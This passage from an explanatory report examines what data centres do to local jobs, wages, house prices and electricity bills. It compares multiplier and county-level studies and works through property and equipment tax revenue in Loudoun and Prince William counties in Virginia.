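Economists can also estimate the local multiplier from what happened when cities gained jobs in the past. In an influential 2010 study of this kind, Enrico Moretti separated tradable industries, which sell mostly to customers elsewhere, from nontradable ones such as restaurants and hairdressers, which serve people nearby. Most factories and most large data centres are in tradable industries. Moretti found that a city gained about 1.6 nontradable jobs for each new tradable job.

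A city may gain factories and restaurants for the same reason, such as a new motorway, which makes it hard to tell whether the factories created the restaurant jobs. Researchers therefore use national trends to predict each city's growth. If carmaking expands across the country, a city that already has many car plants should gain jobs for reasons unrelated to its own roads or taxes. The researchers then measure how many other jobs follow from that predicted growth. Because they use actual employment data, their results include some of the losses that input-output models leave out.

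Later estimates vary widely. Van Dijk (2015) repeated Moretti's analysis with a different way of predicting growth and found 0.84 nontradable jobs for each tradable one, about half of Moretti's figure. But van Dijk's *Local employment multipliers in U.S. cities* (2017) found 1.6 to 1.7. *Local job multipliers revisited* (2022), which addressed problems such as arbitrary time periods and the omission of less populous regions, found only 0.5. What Works Growth, a British research centre, reviewed such studies and found an average of 0.9 nontradable jobs, plus 0.4 jobs in other tradable businesses.

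Bartik and Sotherland (2019) estimate in *Realistic Local Job Multipliers* that 100 new jobs lead to 40 others almost immediately and 90 after two years, as suppliers and shops expand. Higher wages and land prices then discourage other employers, and after five years only 50 of those additional jobs remain. A study that stopped after two years would therefore count nearly twice as many additional jobs as one that continued for five.

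Those figures are for a commuting zone, a group of counties that share a labour market. The long-run figure is about 90 further jobs for a state and 10 for a county. Bartik and Sotherland advise officials to check whether a project still makes sense if the input-output model's multiplier, which counts the direct job, is reduced by a quarter to a third. For Virginia, that would reduce the total from 31,502 jobs to between 21,000 and 23,600, and remove a third to a half of the additional jobs.

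The number of further jobs also depends on the supply of workers. *Local Multipliers, Unemployment and Migration* reports larger multipliers in American cities with higher unemployment, and *Local Multipliers, Mobility, and Agglomeration Economies* reports no multiplier where workers rarely move. An input-output forecast is therefore probably less exaggerated for a town like Jay, which lost hundreds of jobs when its mill closed, than for Abilene, where contractors were already short of electricians. But in the first study, most of the further jobs went to people from other regions, and existing residents gained no significant number.

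### High wages and small workforces

A well-paid technician can spend more on restaurants, childcare and house repairs than a low-paid warehouse worker. Van Dijk found that each high-wage tradable job led to between 2.0 and 2.3 nontradable jobs, while low-wage jobs had no significant effect. Bartik and Sotherland found that each high-tech job led to 0.7 further jobs in an average commuting zone, and 1.9 in the fifth of zones with the largest share of high-tech employment, where firms benefit from each other's workers and ideas. The higher figure may apply in Northern Virginia, but almost certainly not in a small mill town.

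The choice of multiplier makes a very large difference to what a town might expect from a data centre with 50 permanent workers:

| Estimate | Area | Further jobs per direct job | Further jobs from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartik and Sotherland, all industries | County | 0.1 | 5 |
| *Local job multipliers revisited*, tradable jobs | Local economy | 0.5 | 25 |
| University of Nebraska–Lincoln Bureau of Business Research, data centre operations | Sarpy County | 1.8 | 90 |
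| Van Dijk, high-wage tradable jobs | City | 2.0 to 2.3 | 100 to 115 |
| PwC, operations and capital spending | United States | 4.5 | 225 |

The lowest figure may be too low for a data centre, which buys far more per worker than an average employer, although much of that spending goes on electricity from elsewhere. It seems reasonable to expect about 25 to 50 further jobs in a town outside a technology cluster.

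Even a high multiplier cannot make up for a very small workforce. If each of the 150 permanent jobs forecast at Jay supported 2.3 others, the data centre would add 345 jobs beyond the site. The old mill, which had 1,500 workers at its peak, would have supported 750 jobs beyond the site if each mill job had supported only 0.5 others.

A small workforce can also inflate the multiplier. In Thompson's model, each job running the data centres supports 1.8 further jobs in Sarpy County, but each job building them supports only about 0.5. A finished data centre spends heavily on power and maintenance but employs few people, so the ratio of supplier jobs to its own staff is high. If it cut half its staff and kept buying the same services, its multiplier would rise even though the town had lost jobs.

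## What happened to jobs, wages and house prices in host counties

Four studies have used American employment records to estimate what happened after data centres arrived, rather than forecasting their effect on the local economy with input-output models. The estimates range from no clear gain to several thousand jobs in a county, and two economists greatly reduced their estimate within months of publishing it.

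### Counties that were already growing

Companies choose data centre sites carefully, so host counties differ from the rest of the country. According to a May 2026 paper by Bahar and Wright, a site needs a very large electricity supply, a link to the main fibre-optic network, land where officials will permit heavy industry and, for some kinds of cooling, plenty of water. Companies compare costs and tax offers only after checking these requirements, which few counties meet. About 92% of American counties still have no data centre, while Loudoun and Prince William counties in Northern Virginia have about 19% of the country's mapped total, according to a National Association of Realtors report covered in Real Estate News' *Will data centers impact housing?* (2026).

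Counties that attract large data centres tend to be growing faster already. Bahar and Wright studied 93 counties that got their first large data centre (more than 100,000 square feet) between 2008 and 2024. From 2003 to 2007, before any of these buildings opened, private employment grew by 13.6% in those counties, against 7.8% in counties that never got one. Because this gap of nearly six percentage points predates the data centres, simply comparing job growth in the two groups after they opened could overstate their effect.

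Comparing host counties with all others, before and after a data centre opens, overstates the effect on jobs because it includes growth that the host counties would have had anyway. When Bahar and Wright made this comparison, data centres appeared to raise private employment by 15%. When they compared each host with counties that had previously grown at the same pace, the estimated gain fell to 4.2%, less than a third of the first estimate.

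Bahar and Wright tried to predict where data centres would go from the number of high-voltage substations each county already had. As data centres spread across the country, counties with many substations gained jobs, but some of these were in manufacturing and finance, where data centres should make little difference. A strong grid seems to go with general growth, so Bahar and Wright used this method only to check whether the effect on jobs was positive.

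### Before and after an opening

Economists often use a method called difference-in-differences to separate the effect of data centres from general growth. They take the change in jobs in places that got a data centre and subtract the change over the same period in places that did not. If employment grows by 12% in the host counties and 9% in the others, they attribute the extra three percentage points to the data centres. This is right only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Researchers cannot observe that directly, but they can check whether employment in the two groups grew at similar rates before the data centres arrived.

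Hicks applied the method to Texas's 254 counties, using quarterly employment records from 2000 to 2024. Texas publishes the names and dates of data centres that receive its tax incentives, so Hicks could tell roughly when each one arrived. Hicks found no gain in the information sector, a broad group that includes data centres, telecoms, publishing and film. The estimates were 153 more jobs per opening in data processing alone and 46 in a narrower group of computing firms, but neither was statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. The one clear gain was about 195 jobs per opening in non-residential building, which includes the construction of data centres.

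Hicks concludes that the new jobs replace others in the same sector. Since 2010, American data processing firms have gained 256,000 jobs while wired telecoms carriers have lost 294,000. Some workers may be doing similar work under a different industry code.

The Texas figures don't prove that the net gain is zero. The estimate of 153 jobs is larger than the permanent staff of many data centres, and it is statistically insignificant because it is imprecise. Fifty new technicians would be hard to detect among the ordinary quarterly changes in a large county's employment. Total employment in host counties was already on a different path before the data centres came, so the main method could not give a usable answer. Hicks relied instead on a quarter-by-quarter comparison, which found no net growth. The published versions of that comparison follow a county for only two years after an opening,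 which may be too short to catch slower effects. The opening dates come from applications for tax incentives, so some of the 195 construction jobs may belong to the crews building the data centre itself.

In Ball State University's *A Data Center Study* (2025), Hicks found one possible exception. Data centres larger than 100,000 square feet appeared to raise professional and technical employment, although many counties with a data centre that size saw no effect.

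Yue and Zeng made a similar comparison for the whole country, looking at what followed a county's first data centre, and found larger gains that took years to build up:

| Change after a county's first data centre | First three years | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Wages | 1.1% | 5% |
| Number of business establishments | 1% | 4.7% |

Most of the gains were in metropolitan counties, where employment rose by 4.1% and wages by 5.5%. Employment and wages barely rose in less populous counties. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* attributes the difference to where data centres get their services. Those in metropolitan areas can find contractors, engineers and equipment suppliers locally, while those in rural counties bring in many specialised services from outside.

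Unemployment fell slightly in the less populous counties. A few residents may have found work, which would matter in a former mill town even if the total number of jobs barely changed. Alternatively, some unemployed people may have moved away.

The metropolitan result is too large to come from a single data centre. In a county with 200,000 jobs, a 4.1% rise is 8,200 jobs, far more than a data centre employs. Part of the explanation is that many counties attracted more data centres after the first, and Yue and Zeng found larger gains where several arrived within five years. But companies may also have picked counties that were about to grow for other reasons, and comparing them with counties that looked similar beforehand can't rule that out.

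### Predicting data centres from older geography

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, tried to get round the companies' choices altogether. They looked for an instrument, which is something that affects how much data centre business a county attracts but has no other influence on its jobs. Their May 2026 version used two:

- The first was how close a county is to a junction on the long-distance fibre network, multiplied by the growth of data centre revenue in China.
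- The second was the county's share of the country's urban college-educated population in 1980, multiplied by the growth of data centre revenue in the rest of the world outside the United States and China.

This method works like the multiplier studies that predicted each city's growth from national trends, but it uses foreign trends, which no American county could have caused. Alvarez and colleagues used the two scores to predict how much data centre business each of about 3,100 counties would gain, and checked whether jobs rose with it.

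The estimates use the total revenue that a county's data centres had earned by a given year, rather than the date the first one opened. From 1995 to 2020, employment rose by 3.9% each time this revenue grew to about 2.7 times its previous level (a one-unit increase in its natural logarithm). Nearly all of this gain was outside data processing, because that industry accounts for less than 1% of a county's jobs.

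Comparing counties only with others in the same state removes the effect of anything that lifted the whole state, such as Texas's rapid growth. The estimated gain then falls from 3.9% to 2.6% and is no longer statistically significant. Its margin of error runs from slightly below zero to almost 6%, so it is compatible with both the original estimate and no gain. The estimated effect on construction jobs falls from 7.1% to 0.3%.

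The May instruments have a further problem. In any one year, growth in China multiplies every county's score by the same number, so it does not change which counties score high. The comparison therefore depends on where the fibre junctions were and where graduates lived in 1980. Counties with many graduates have prospered since 1995 for reasons that include software, finance and medicine. When the calculation uses only whether a county ever had a data centre, the coefficient implies about 19% more jobs. That would be 7,600 more jobs in a county with 40,000, far more than a few data centres could explain.

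Alvarez and colleagues have since replaced both instruments. The new ones identify places where the terrain made long-distance routes cheap to build, and places where a data centre can connect to the main fibre network. Fibre companies often laid their cables along existing railway lines because the land was already assembled. The new instrument does not systematically predict how counties fared before the modern data centre boom, as a measure of general prosperity probably would. Alvarez and colleagues still find gains in total employment, construction jobs and business establishments, and now in payroll too. The 3.9% and 2.6% figures come from the earlier instruments, so they are provisional.

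### The revision of Bahar and Wright

The May paper by Bahar and Wright used synthetic control, which compared each host county with a weighted mix of counties without a large data centre. The mix was chosen so that its employment had closely followed the host's for years before the data centre opened, and any gap afterwards was the estimated effect. After six years, total private employment was 4.2% higher than in the mix, and other methods gave about 5%. Construction employment was 11% higher and information employment 22% higher.

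Some details suggested that these estimated gains were too large. Counties with a single large data centre gained 5.8% in total employment, while those with two or more gained only 2.5%. In a county with 36,000 private jobs, 5.8% is about 2,100 jobs. If the data centre employed 125 people, each would have supported nearly 16 other jobs, many times the usual estimates of the local multiplier. In an excerpt published later, Bahar and Wright called the 22% rise in information jobs "the least settled of our findings" and said part of it might reflect the kind of place that attracts large cloud companies.

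Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* covers roughly twice as many data centres as the earlier brief and uses a different comparison. It replaced that brief on the same web page.

| | May 2026 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | About 770 | About 1,500 |
| Comparison | Mixes of counties without a large data centre | Places where companies announced a data centre and then cancelled it (52 projects) |
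| Main result for jobs | Total private employment up 4% to 5% | Data processing jobs up 56% and telecoms jobs up 43% |
| Number of jobs | About 4,400 in the median host county | Roughly 100 to 200 in a typical host county |
| Wages | Up about 3% | Unchanged |
| House prices | Up 2%, not statistically significant | Up 2% to 5% |

Counties where a data centre project was cancelled are a useful comparison because a company had already chosen them. They had probably met the same requirements for power, land and fibre as the counties where data centres opened, and they may have had similar prospects. Economists have studied factory openings similarly, by comparing the county that won the factory with the runner-up.

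The revised brief reports larger percentage gains than the May version but far fewer jobs. Data processing employs few people in most counties, so adding a modest number of technicians produces a large percentage increase. In the May version, a 43% rise in information jobs in the median county with only hyperscale centres came to about 290 people. The two job totals are not exactly comparable, because the earlier 4,400 covered the whole private economy, while the revised 100 to 200 come from the gains in data processing and telecoms. But the text of the revised brief no longer mentions any rise in total private employment.

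The results differ by type of data centre in both versions. In the revised one, data processing jobs grow around both hyperscale and colocation centres, but telecoms jobs grow only around hyperscale ones. Brookings explains that a hyperscale campus needs high-capacity fibre connections and centres to run its network, whereas the tenants of a colocation building may have no staff nearby. A colocation project like the one proposed at Jay would probably bring fewer jobs beyond its own staff than a hyperscale campus would.

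Cancelled projects are also an imperfect comparison, because companies sometimes give up on a site when residents object or the utility can't supply enough power, and either reason may be linked to how fast the area is growing. Fifty-two projects is also a small sample, and Bahar and Wright acknowledge that their year-by-year estimates are noisy. The revised result is still easier to believe, because it comes from comparing places that companies wanted, and because 100 to 200 jobs is about what one or two large data centres employ, plus a few network engineers.

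Commentators had already used the first result. Wachtel's *The Data-Center Panic Is Overblown*, in The Atlantic, cited the rise of 4% to 5% in employment and 3% to 4% in wages as evidence that data centres bring good jobs at attractive pay. Straight Arrow's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact* repeated the same figures. The Atlantic article links to the Brookings page, which now reports that wages did not change. Marginal Revolution's *Data centers are good* (2026) soon also quoted the abstract of the May paper by Alvarez and colleagues, with its results from the original instruments.

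Bahar and Wright also seem to differ about who gets the jobs. Bahar told Wachtel that locals tend to fill them. Wright told Straight Arrow that the jobs often go to outside workers, especially in rural areas, because the work needs specialised skills. Both may be right about different counties, since a city has more trained technicians than a small town.

Wright also described night-time satellite images of host areas, which economists use as a rough measure of economic activity. The community around a large new factory grows brighter over time, while a data centre appears as a bright dot and the land around it changes little. This fits the revised result much better than the original.

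### Why the estimates differ

The disagreement is clearest when the results are turned into jobs for the same place. Suppose a county has 40,000 jobs, a little more than the median hyperscale county had in the May paper:

| Estimate | Jobs gained |
|---|---|
| Hicks, each opening in Texas | About 195 in non-residential building, no clear gain in information |
| Brookings, revised result for a typical host county | 100 to 200 |
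| Alvarez and colleagues, May version, within states | 1,040, not statistically significant |
| Yue and Zeng, longer run | 1,400 |
| Alvarez and colleagues, May version, all counties | 1,560 |
| Bahar and Wright, May version | 1,680 |

The four largest estimates come from studies of total employment, in which a percentage effect applies to every job in the county, including those at schools, shops and hospitals. The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of comparison counties. If a host county with 40,000 jobs would have grown one percentage point faster than the comparison counties even without a data centre, the estimate includes 400 jobs that the data centre did not create, which is more than most data centres employ. The industries closest to data centres are much smaller, so the same error there amounts to only a few jobs.

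The studies also differ in what they measure. Hicks estimates the effect of each additional opening. Yue and Zeng follow a county after its first data centre, so their longer-run figure includes the effects of any that opened later. Alvarez and colleagues measure the total size of the industry in a county, which gives more weight to places with many data centres. Hicks's estimate should be the most relevant to a council deciding on a single data centre, although it is also one of the least precise.

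The results for rural areas conflict. Yue and Zeng found almost no job gains outside metropolitan counties, but the May paper by Bahar and Wright found a larger percentage gain in rural counties (5.6%) than in urban ones (3.3%). This is probably partly because of how Bahar and Wright defined "rural". They called a host county rural if it had fewer jobs than the median host, and hosts are much larger than ordinary counties, so some of their rural counties may well be on the edge of a metropolitan area. They have also since replaced the comparison behind their rural figure, so Yue and Zeng's finding is the safer guide for a small, remote town.

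The gain may also have changed over time, but the evidence conflicts on whether it grew or shrank. Hicks found that Texas counties that got data centres around 2013 to 2015 gained more than those that got them later. In the May paper, counties whose first large data centre opened between 2015 and 2019 gained more than earlier hosts.

### Who gains when houses cost more

House prices are the only outcome on which the newest versions of the studies largely agree. Bahar and Wright's revised paper finds a rise of 2% to 5%. In the May version of Alvarez and colleagues' paper, each one-unit increase in log revenue added nearly 18 percentage points to house price growth between 1995 and 2020, when prices in the average county rose by 109%. Unlike the effects on total employment and construction, this effect persisted, at almost 14 points, when they compared counties within the same state. Their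 later version also finds sustained increases in house prices.

A 2% to 5% rise adds $6,000 to $15,000 to the price of a $300,000 house. Owners receive this money if they sell and can borrow against it if they stay, but first-time buyers have to pay it. If rents rise by the same percentage, a tenant paying $1,200 a month pays $24 to $60 more each month, much less than the $1,000 rise in Abilene. In the first version of their work, Bahar and Wright found that wages rose slightly more than house prices, leaving an ordinary worker about as well off as before, or slightly better off. With wages unchanged, tenants who do not get one of the new jobs are likely to be worse off.

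The tax records that Alvarez and colleagues used partly support this reading. In the May version, total wages reported by a county's taxpayers rose by 5.9% by 2020, and so did the number of tax returns. The average wage per return therefore barely changed, and the county earned more mainly because it had more taxpayers. The 5% rise in wages that Yue and Zeng found is evidence against this reading, at least for metropolitan counties.

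George Mason University's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025) reports that homes in Northern Virginia sell for more when they are closer to a data centre. The roads, utilities and employers that attract data centres also attract homebuyers, as Straight Arrow points out, so the data centres may not be the cause of the higher prices.

*The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents* (Liu, 2026) compared homes within 1.5 miles of a data centre in Virginia or Texas with homes five to ten miles away, before and after the data centre was completed. The average effect on prices was close to zero. This is consistent with a rise of 2% to 5% across a county, because a data centre could raise demand for housing everywhere within commuting distance. Prices would then rise both near it and several miles away, and the comparison would show no difference.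 Noise could also lower the prices of the nearest homes while the extra demand raises them.

### Electricity bills

A data centre can raise or lower other people's electricity prices. Much of a household bill pays for power stations and wires, whose cost does not depend on how much electricity people use in a given month. Suppose these fixed costs are $100 million a year and customers use a billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the fixed cost is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre uses another 250 million kilowatt-hours a year and needs no new equipment, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to 8 cents. If the utility has to spend another $50 million a year to serve the data centre and spreads that cost over all customers, it rises to 12 cents.

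Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that a 10% increase in a state's data centre capacity lowered average residential electricity prices by about 0.4%. Between 2019 and 2024 capacity grew by 160% in the average customer's state, which would have cut prices by about 6%. Because companies don't choose data centre locations at random, the researchers predicted growth from the length of interstate highway that a 1947 plan gave each state. Highway length is a fairly weak predictor. The results are also state averages, so they can't show what happened to the customers of a single small utility. Two of the three authors work at EPRI, the power industry's research institute.

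The county studies disagree about electricity prices. Yue and Zeng found that retail electricity prices rose by about 5% after a data centre opened, but they could measure this only where a utility's territory was small enough to isolate the effect. Hicks found no increase in residential electricity prices in Texas between 2010 and 2023. In the May version of their paper, Alvarez and colleagues found that electricity prices rose by 0.9% for each one-unit increase in log revenue, but almost all of the increase disappeared in comparisons within states. In their later version, prices rise only some years after the data centres arrive. On this evidence, data centres had no large, general effect on household bills up to about 2023, though some local customers may have paid more.

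Watten and colleagues warn that this could change when new demand outgrows the supply of power. In the PJM region, a shared electricity market covering 65 million people in 13 states, power supply costs rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, and Brookings attributes nearly two-thirds of the increase to data centres. That portion is roughly $125 for each person in the region, although businesses pay some of it.

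Texas may face a similar increase. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled 371 announced projects in the state, with a total demand of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. That is nearly twice the data centre capacity added nationwide from 2015 to 2024, by Watten and colleagues' count. In one representative case, the projects raised residential costs by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $16.40 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. About two-thirds of the increase came from higher wholesale prices and the rest from transmission charges.

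The increase fell to 0.92 cents when Zhou and colleagues assumed that new gas power stations could be built near the data centres, and rose to 1.87 cents when they assumed that data centres would not share transmission costs. Companies may also cancel many of the announced projects, which would make the increase smaller.

Higher wholesale electricity prices affect households far beyond the host county. A household 100 miles away can pay more for electricity without getting any of the jobs or local tax revenue. Within the host county, a homeowner may gain more from a higher house price than they lose to higher electricity costs, while a tenant with the same electricity bill doesn't benefit from the higher house price.

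### How far the results apply to the newest campuses

Most of the data in these studies predates the giant AI campuses. The May results from Alvarez and colleagues go up to 2020. The employment records used by Hicks and by Bahar and Wright end in 2024, before any building opened at Abilene or Richland Parish.

The buildings in the older data are also much smaller. The median large data centre in the May paper by Bahar and Wright has 211,000 square feet, about a nineteenth of the combined area of the eight buildings at Abilene. They put the cost of a typical hyperscale campus at $500 million to $2 billion, less than a fifteenth of Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene. A campus as large as Abilene could affect wages and rents in ways that no study of smaller buildings would detect, especially while several thousand builders are in town.

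Developers are also building data centres in more remote places. Large ones due to open in 2027 are a median of 34 miles from a major city centre, 26% further than in 2026, according to Atlanta Agent Magazine's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?*. The typical large data centre had 116 homes per square mile around it in 2017 and has 32 in 2026. If Yue and Zeng are right about less populous counties, data centres there should create few jobs beyond the site. In a Ball State University publication, Hicks suggested that AI centres may bring more engineers and computing staff than older ones did, but called this "a very tentative hope".

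## How a data centre is taxed and what the local government receives

A remote county that gains few jobs from a data centre can still collect a lot of tax from it. The amount depends on what the assessor counts as taxable, how fast the taxable value of the servers falls and what rate the county charges. Loudoun and Prince William, the Virginia counties with the two largest data centre markets, publish enough figures to calculate a sample yearly tax bill.

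### Land and buildings

Data centres in Prince William County paid $221.8 million in tax on land and buildings for 2025, according to the county's *2025 Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report* (2026). The county assessed this property at about $22 billion, so the tax was roughly 1% of its value.

The assessed value of a data centre building depends heavily on who owns the machinery inside it. In what Prince William County calls a turnkey data centre, the generators, chillers and batteries usually belong to the owner of the building, and the county values them as part of it. In a powered shell, the landlord provides the structure and the connections, and the tenant installs the rest. If the lease lets the tenant remove the machinery when it ends, the county taxes the machinery separately as business property. Turnkey buildings in the county have an average assessed value of $1,576 per square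 foot, compared with $386 for powered shells.

The value of a turnkey data centre depends mainly on its power capacity. If the owner doesn't report it, county staff estimate it from other sources such as the building plans, sometimes by counting the backup generators. Since 2022 state law has required assessors to value the fixed machinery at its replacement cost, less wear. Prince William still values the land and the shell from the rent they could earn.

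About a quarter of the $22 billion is land with no data centre on it, including sites for substations. The county uses a base value of $2.3 million an acre for such land, because developers have been paying at least that much. It therefore collects tax from a site years before any servers are installed, but would lose some of that revenue if developers stopped bidding for land.

### Servers and depreciation

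The equipment tax on servers follows a simple formula:

tax for the year = original cost × depreciation factor × tax rate

The depreciation factor is the share of the purchase price that the county still counts as taxable value. The schedule in Prince William County's *Business Tangible Property Tax* sets it at 50% in the first year, 35% in the second, 20% in the third, 10% in the fourth and 5% from the fifth year on. The 2026 rate is $4.50 per $100 of taxable value and applies to property in the county on 1 January.

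Suppose a company installs $1 billion of servers at once. The table shows the tax if it never replaces them, and if it replaces a fifth of them each year from the second year on, at the same price:

| Year | Taxable value, no replacement | Tax, no replacement | Tax, a fifth replaced each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 million | $22.5 million | $22.5 million |
| 2 | $350 million | $15.8 million | $17.1 million |
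| 3 | $200 million | $9.0 million | $13.1 million |
| 4 | $100 million | $4.5 million | $11.3 million |
| 5 | $50 million | $2.3 million | $10.8 million |
| Total | | $54.0 million | $74.7 million |

Without replacement, the tax falls by 90% in four years. With steady replacement, it levels off at $10.8 million, less than half the first payment. A county that planned its spending around the first year's revenue would be short of money in either case. If the company replaced everything at once every five years, the tax would jump back to $22.5 million in the sixth year and then fall again.

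Companies are keeping servers for longer. Prince William County reports that the usual life has risen from three or four years to five or six. It says this makes the revenue more stable and predictable, but longer use also reduces the revenue. For $1 billion of servers with evenly spaced replacement, the schedule yields an average of $12.9 million a year if each server lasts four years and $9.4 million if it lasts six. The county's *Data Center Fiscal Impact Analysis* (2022) had already warned that companies were taking longer to fill their buildings and keeping equipment longer. AI chips may partly offset the loss in revenue, because companies often upgrade them sooner than the rest of the server.

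The county's records are consistent with this arithmetic. Data centres there reported equipment that cost $21.1 billion, and its taxable value in 2025 was $5.9 billion, or 28% of the cost. If equipment were replaced steadily over five years, the share would be 24%. A higher share makes sense in this county because much of the equipment is new.

Changing the tax rate can affect revenue as much as attracting more servers. Prince William charged only $1.25 per $100 on computers until 2019. At that rate, the servers in the example would have yielded $15 million over five years instead of $54 million. The county raised the rate from $2.15 to $3.70 in 2024, and its revenue from data centre computers rose from $66.4 million to $123.9 million. Most of that increase came from the higher rate, since taxable value, calculated by dividing revenue by the rate, grew by only about 8%. In 2025 the county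 raised the rate again, to $4.15, and revenue reached $218.1 million. This time most of the increase came from growth in taxable value, and the county attributes only about $24 million of the $94 million to the higher rate.

A lower rate can still bring in more money if the depreciation schedule is slower. Loudoun charges $4.15, but from 2026 it counts 60% of the cost of data centre computers in the first year, then 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%, according to DMA, a tax consultancy. Loudoun would collect $66.4 million over five years on the same $1 billion of servers, $12.4 million more than Prince William. Henrico EDA, the development agency of a county near Richmond, publishes an even slower schedule, starting at 75% and reaching 18% in the fifth year.

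### Loudoun County

Loudoun County has the largest concentration of data centres in the world. It expects about $1.3 billion in data centre tax for the budget year that ends in June 2027, according to Royal Examiner. The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia policy research group, says this is 40% of the general fund, the county's main account for everyday spending.

Other published shares range from 31% to 45% because they cover different years and divide by different totals. JLARC calculated that data centres provided 31% of Loudoun's local revenue in fiscal 2023. Buddy Rizer, the county's director of economic development, gave 38% of the general fund in a slide presentation, *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land* (2025). *FY 2027 Budget* (2026), a review by the citizens' group Loudoun Coalition, gives 45% of all local taxes for fiscal 2027 and 69% of the year's increase in tax revenue. The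 69% figure is the most worrying for the county, since most of its budget growth now depends on one industry.

Homeowners have received part of the benefit through a cut in the property tax rate, from $1.285 per $100 of value in fiscal 2012 to $0.805 now. Rizer calculates that this saves the owner of an average home, assessed at $735,800, about $3,531 a year.

That calculation exaggerates the saving because it applies the old rate to today's house price. Counties often lower their rates as prices rise, with or without data centres, because an unchanged rate would bring in more money every year. If the assessment on a house has risen 60% since 2012, its owner pays almost the same tax now as in 2012. The board kept the rate at $0.805 for 2026, but the average homeowner's bill was still due to rise by about $141, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget,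 Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*. Data centres have clearly kept residents' taxes lower than they would have been, though probably by less than $3,531 for the average home.

Loudoun County has found the revenue hard to predict. Until 2021 it routinely came in well above the forecast, Bisnow reports. Finance staff then tried to forecast it more accurately so that the county could spend more of it, but they overestimated. They had expected equipment worth $11.2 billion and found $10.1 billion, which left the budget $60 million short, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Loudoun County budget hit by data center $60m tax revenue shortfall*. The tax depended on how many servers companies had installed by 1 January, and staff thought a chip shortage during the Covid-19 pandemic might have delayed deliveries.

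Data centre revenue stalled again before the fiscal 2024 budget. Loudoun Coalition's *Finance Work Group Report on County Budget* (2023) described that year's 5.7% growth in spending as "constrained" compared with the 7% to 9% the board had approved in most years of the previous decade. Residents and staff had become used to that faster growth, which few counties could afford.

In 2023 the board set up the Revenue Stabilization Fund to protect the budget from such swings. It planned to set aside about 10% of data centre revenue, initially about $73 million, and to refill the fund within three years of using it, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund*. The fund would have covered the $60 million shortfall. But with revenue at $1.3 billion, a 10% reserve is enough for one bad year but not for a lasting decline. The proposed fiscal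 2026 budget included another $47.7 million for the fund, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*.

Forecasts can also be too low. When supervisors were discussing the fund, the county administrator told them the county would collect much more than expected that year. In 2025 the assessed value of Loudoun's data centres rose from $23.7 billion to $42.3 billion, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Future of Property Values and Power in Virginia's Loudoun County*.

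Loudoun Coalition says supervisors now recognise that the construction boom will end. It wants the county to slow its annual spending growth and to use surplus data centre revenue instead of borrowing. The county has begun doing the latter. Its latest six-year plan for roads, schools and other public buildings draws $1.25 billion from local taxes, up from $903 million in a plan two years earlier, while borrowing has barely changed. This is a sensible use of uncertain money, because a county can postpone a new road more easily than dismiss teachers. It will also leave the county with less debt to repay if the revenue falls.

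### The claim of $26 for every $1

According to Columbia Gorge News, Loudoun officials say the county receives about $26 in tax for every $1 it spends on services for data centres. Rizer's slides show the ratio as "26 / 1" with no calculation. The ratio appears to be the tax that data centres pay divided by the county spending that officials attribute to them. If the tax is $1 billion, the spending would be about $38 million.

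The tax from data centres is easy to measure, but the cost of serving them is harder to measure because officials have to decide how much of the spending on police, fire crews, roads and administration to assign to buildings that few people visit. A method that divides costs by the number of residents or workers will assign very little to data centres. It would also normally assign them none of the cost of schools, the largest expense in Loudoun's budget at $2.1 billion out of $5.4 billion, because it counts the cost of educating employees' children against the employees' homes.

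The ratio also leaves out effects that don't appear in the county's accounts. Other electricity customers may pay for new power lines, the state gives up sales tax, and people who live nearby put up with noise. The ratio also doesn't include what the land would have earned under another use, although few other uses would earn as much as a data centre. Rizer's slides give an assessed value of $858 per square foot for data centres in Loudoun and $258 for general commercial buildings.

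Because the spending is so small, a modest error in it changes the ratio sharply. If the true cost were three times as high, about $115 million, the ratio would fall from 26 to less than 9, but the county would still keep $885 million of every $1 billion. The conclusion that data centres pay Loudoun far more than they cost it is therefore fairly safe, even though the figure of 26 is unreliable. Staff in the five Virginia counties with the most data centres also told JLARC that the centres cost little to serve.

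The ratio is a poor basis for forecasts elsewhere because it depends on Loudoun's equipment tax, which many places don't charge or charge at a much lower rate.

### The range across other places

JLARC found that in fiscal 2023, data centres provided 31% of local revenue in Loudoun, the highest share among the five Virginia localities with relatively mature markets. The share was 7% in Prince William and under 1% in the locality with the lowest share. Prince William's share has almost certainly risen since, because its total revenue from data centres grew from $166.4 million in 2023 to $465.9 million in 2025.

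Much of the range comes from the number of data centres and the size of the county. To remove those differences, JLARC calculated what various counties would collect over five years from the same $150 million of computer equipment. The totals ran from $0.4 million to $10.8 million. Some counties had cut their rates sharply to attract the industry.

Researchers at the University of Georgia reviewed a small number of projects around Atlanta and described a representative complex of three buildings, worth more than $2 billion with its land and equipment. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) estimates that the complex would owe $33.6 million a year in tax at the average local rate. Abatements reduce this by $5.9 million, or nearly 18%, which leaves $27.8 million to collect (the figures are rounded).

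That is at most 1.4% of the value of the complex, but it is a large sum for a site with few employees. If the complex employed 150 people, to take an illustrative number, local governments would collect about $185,000 per employee. The estimate covers one year, and the tax bill would fall as the servers aged unless the companies replaced them. A rural county that gave a larger abatement would keep a smaller share.

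### What reduces the gain

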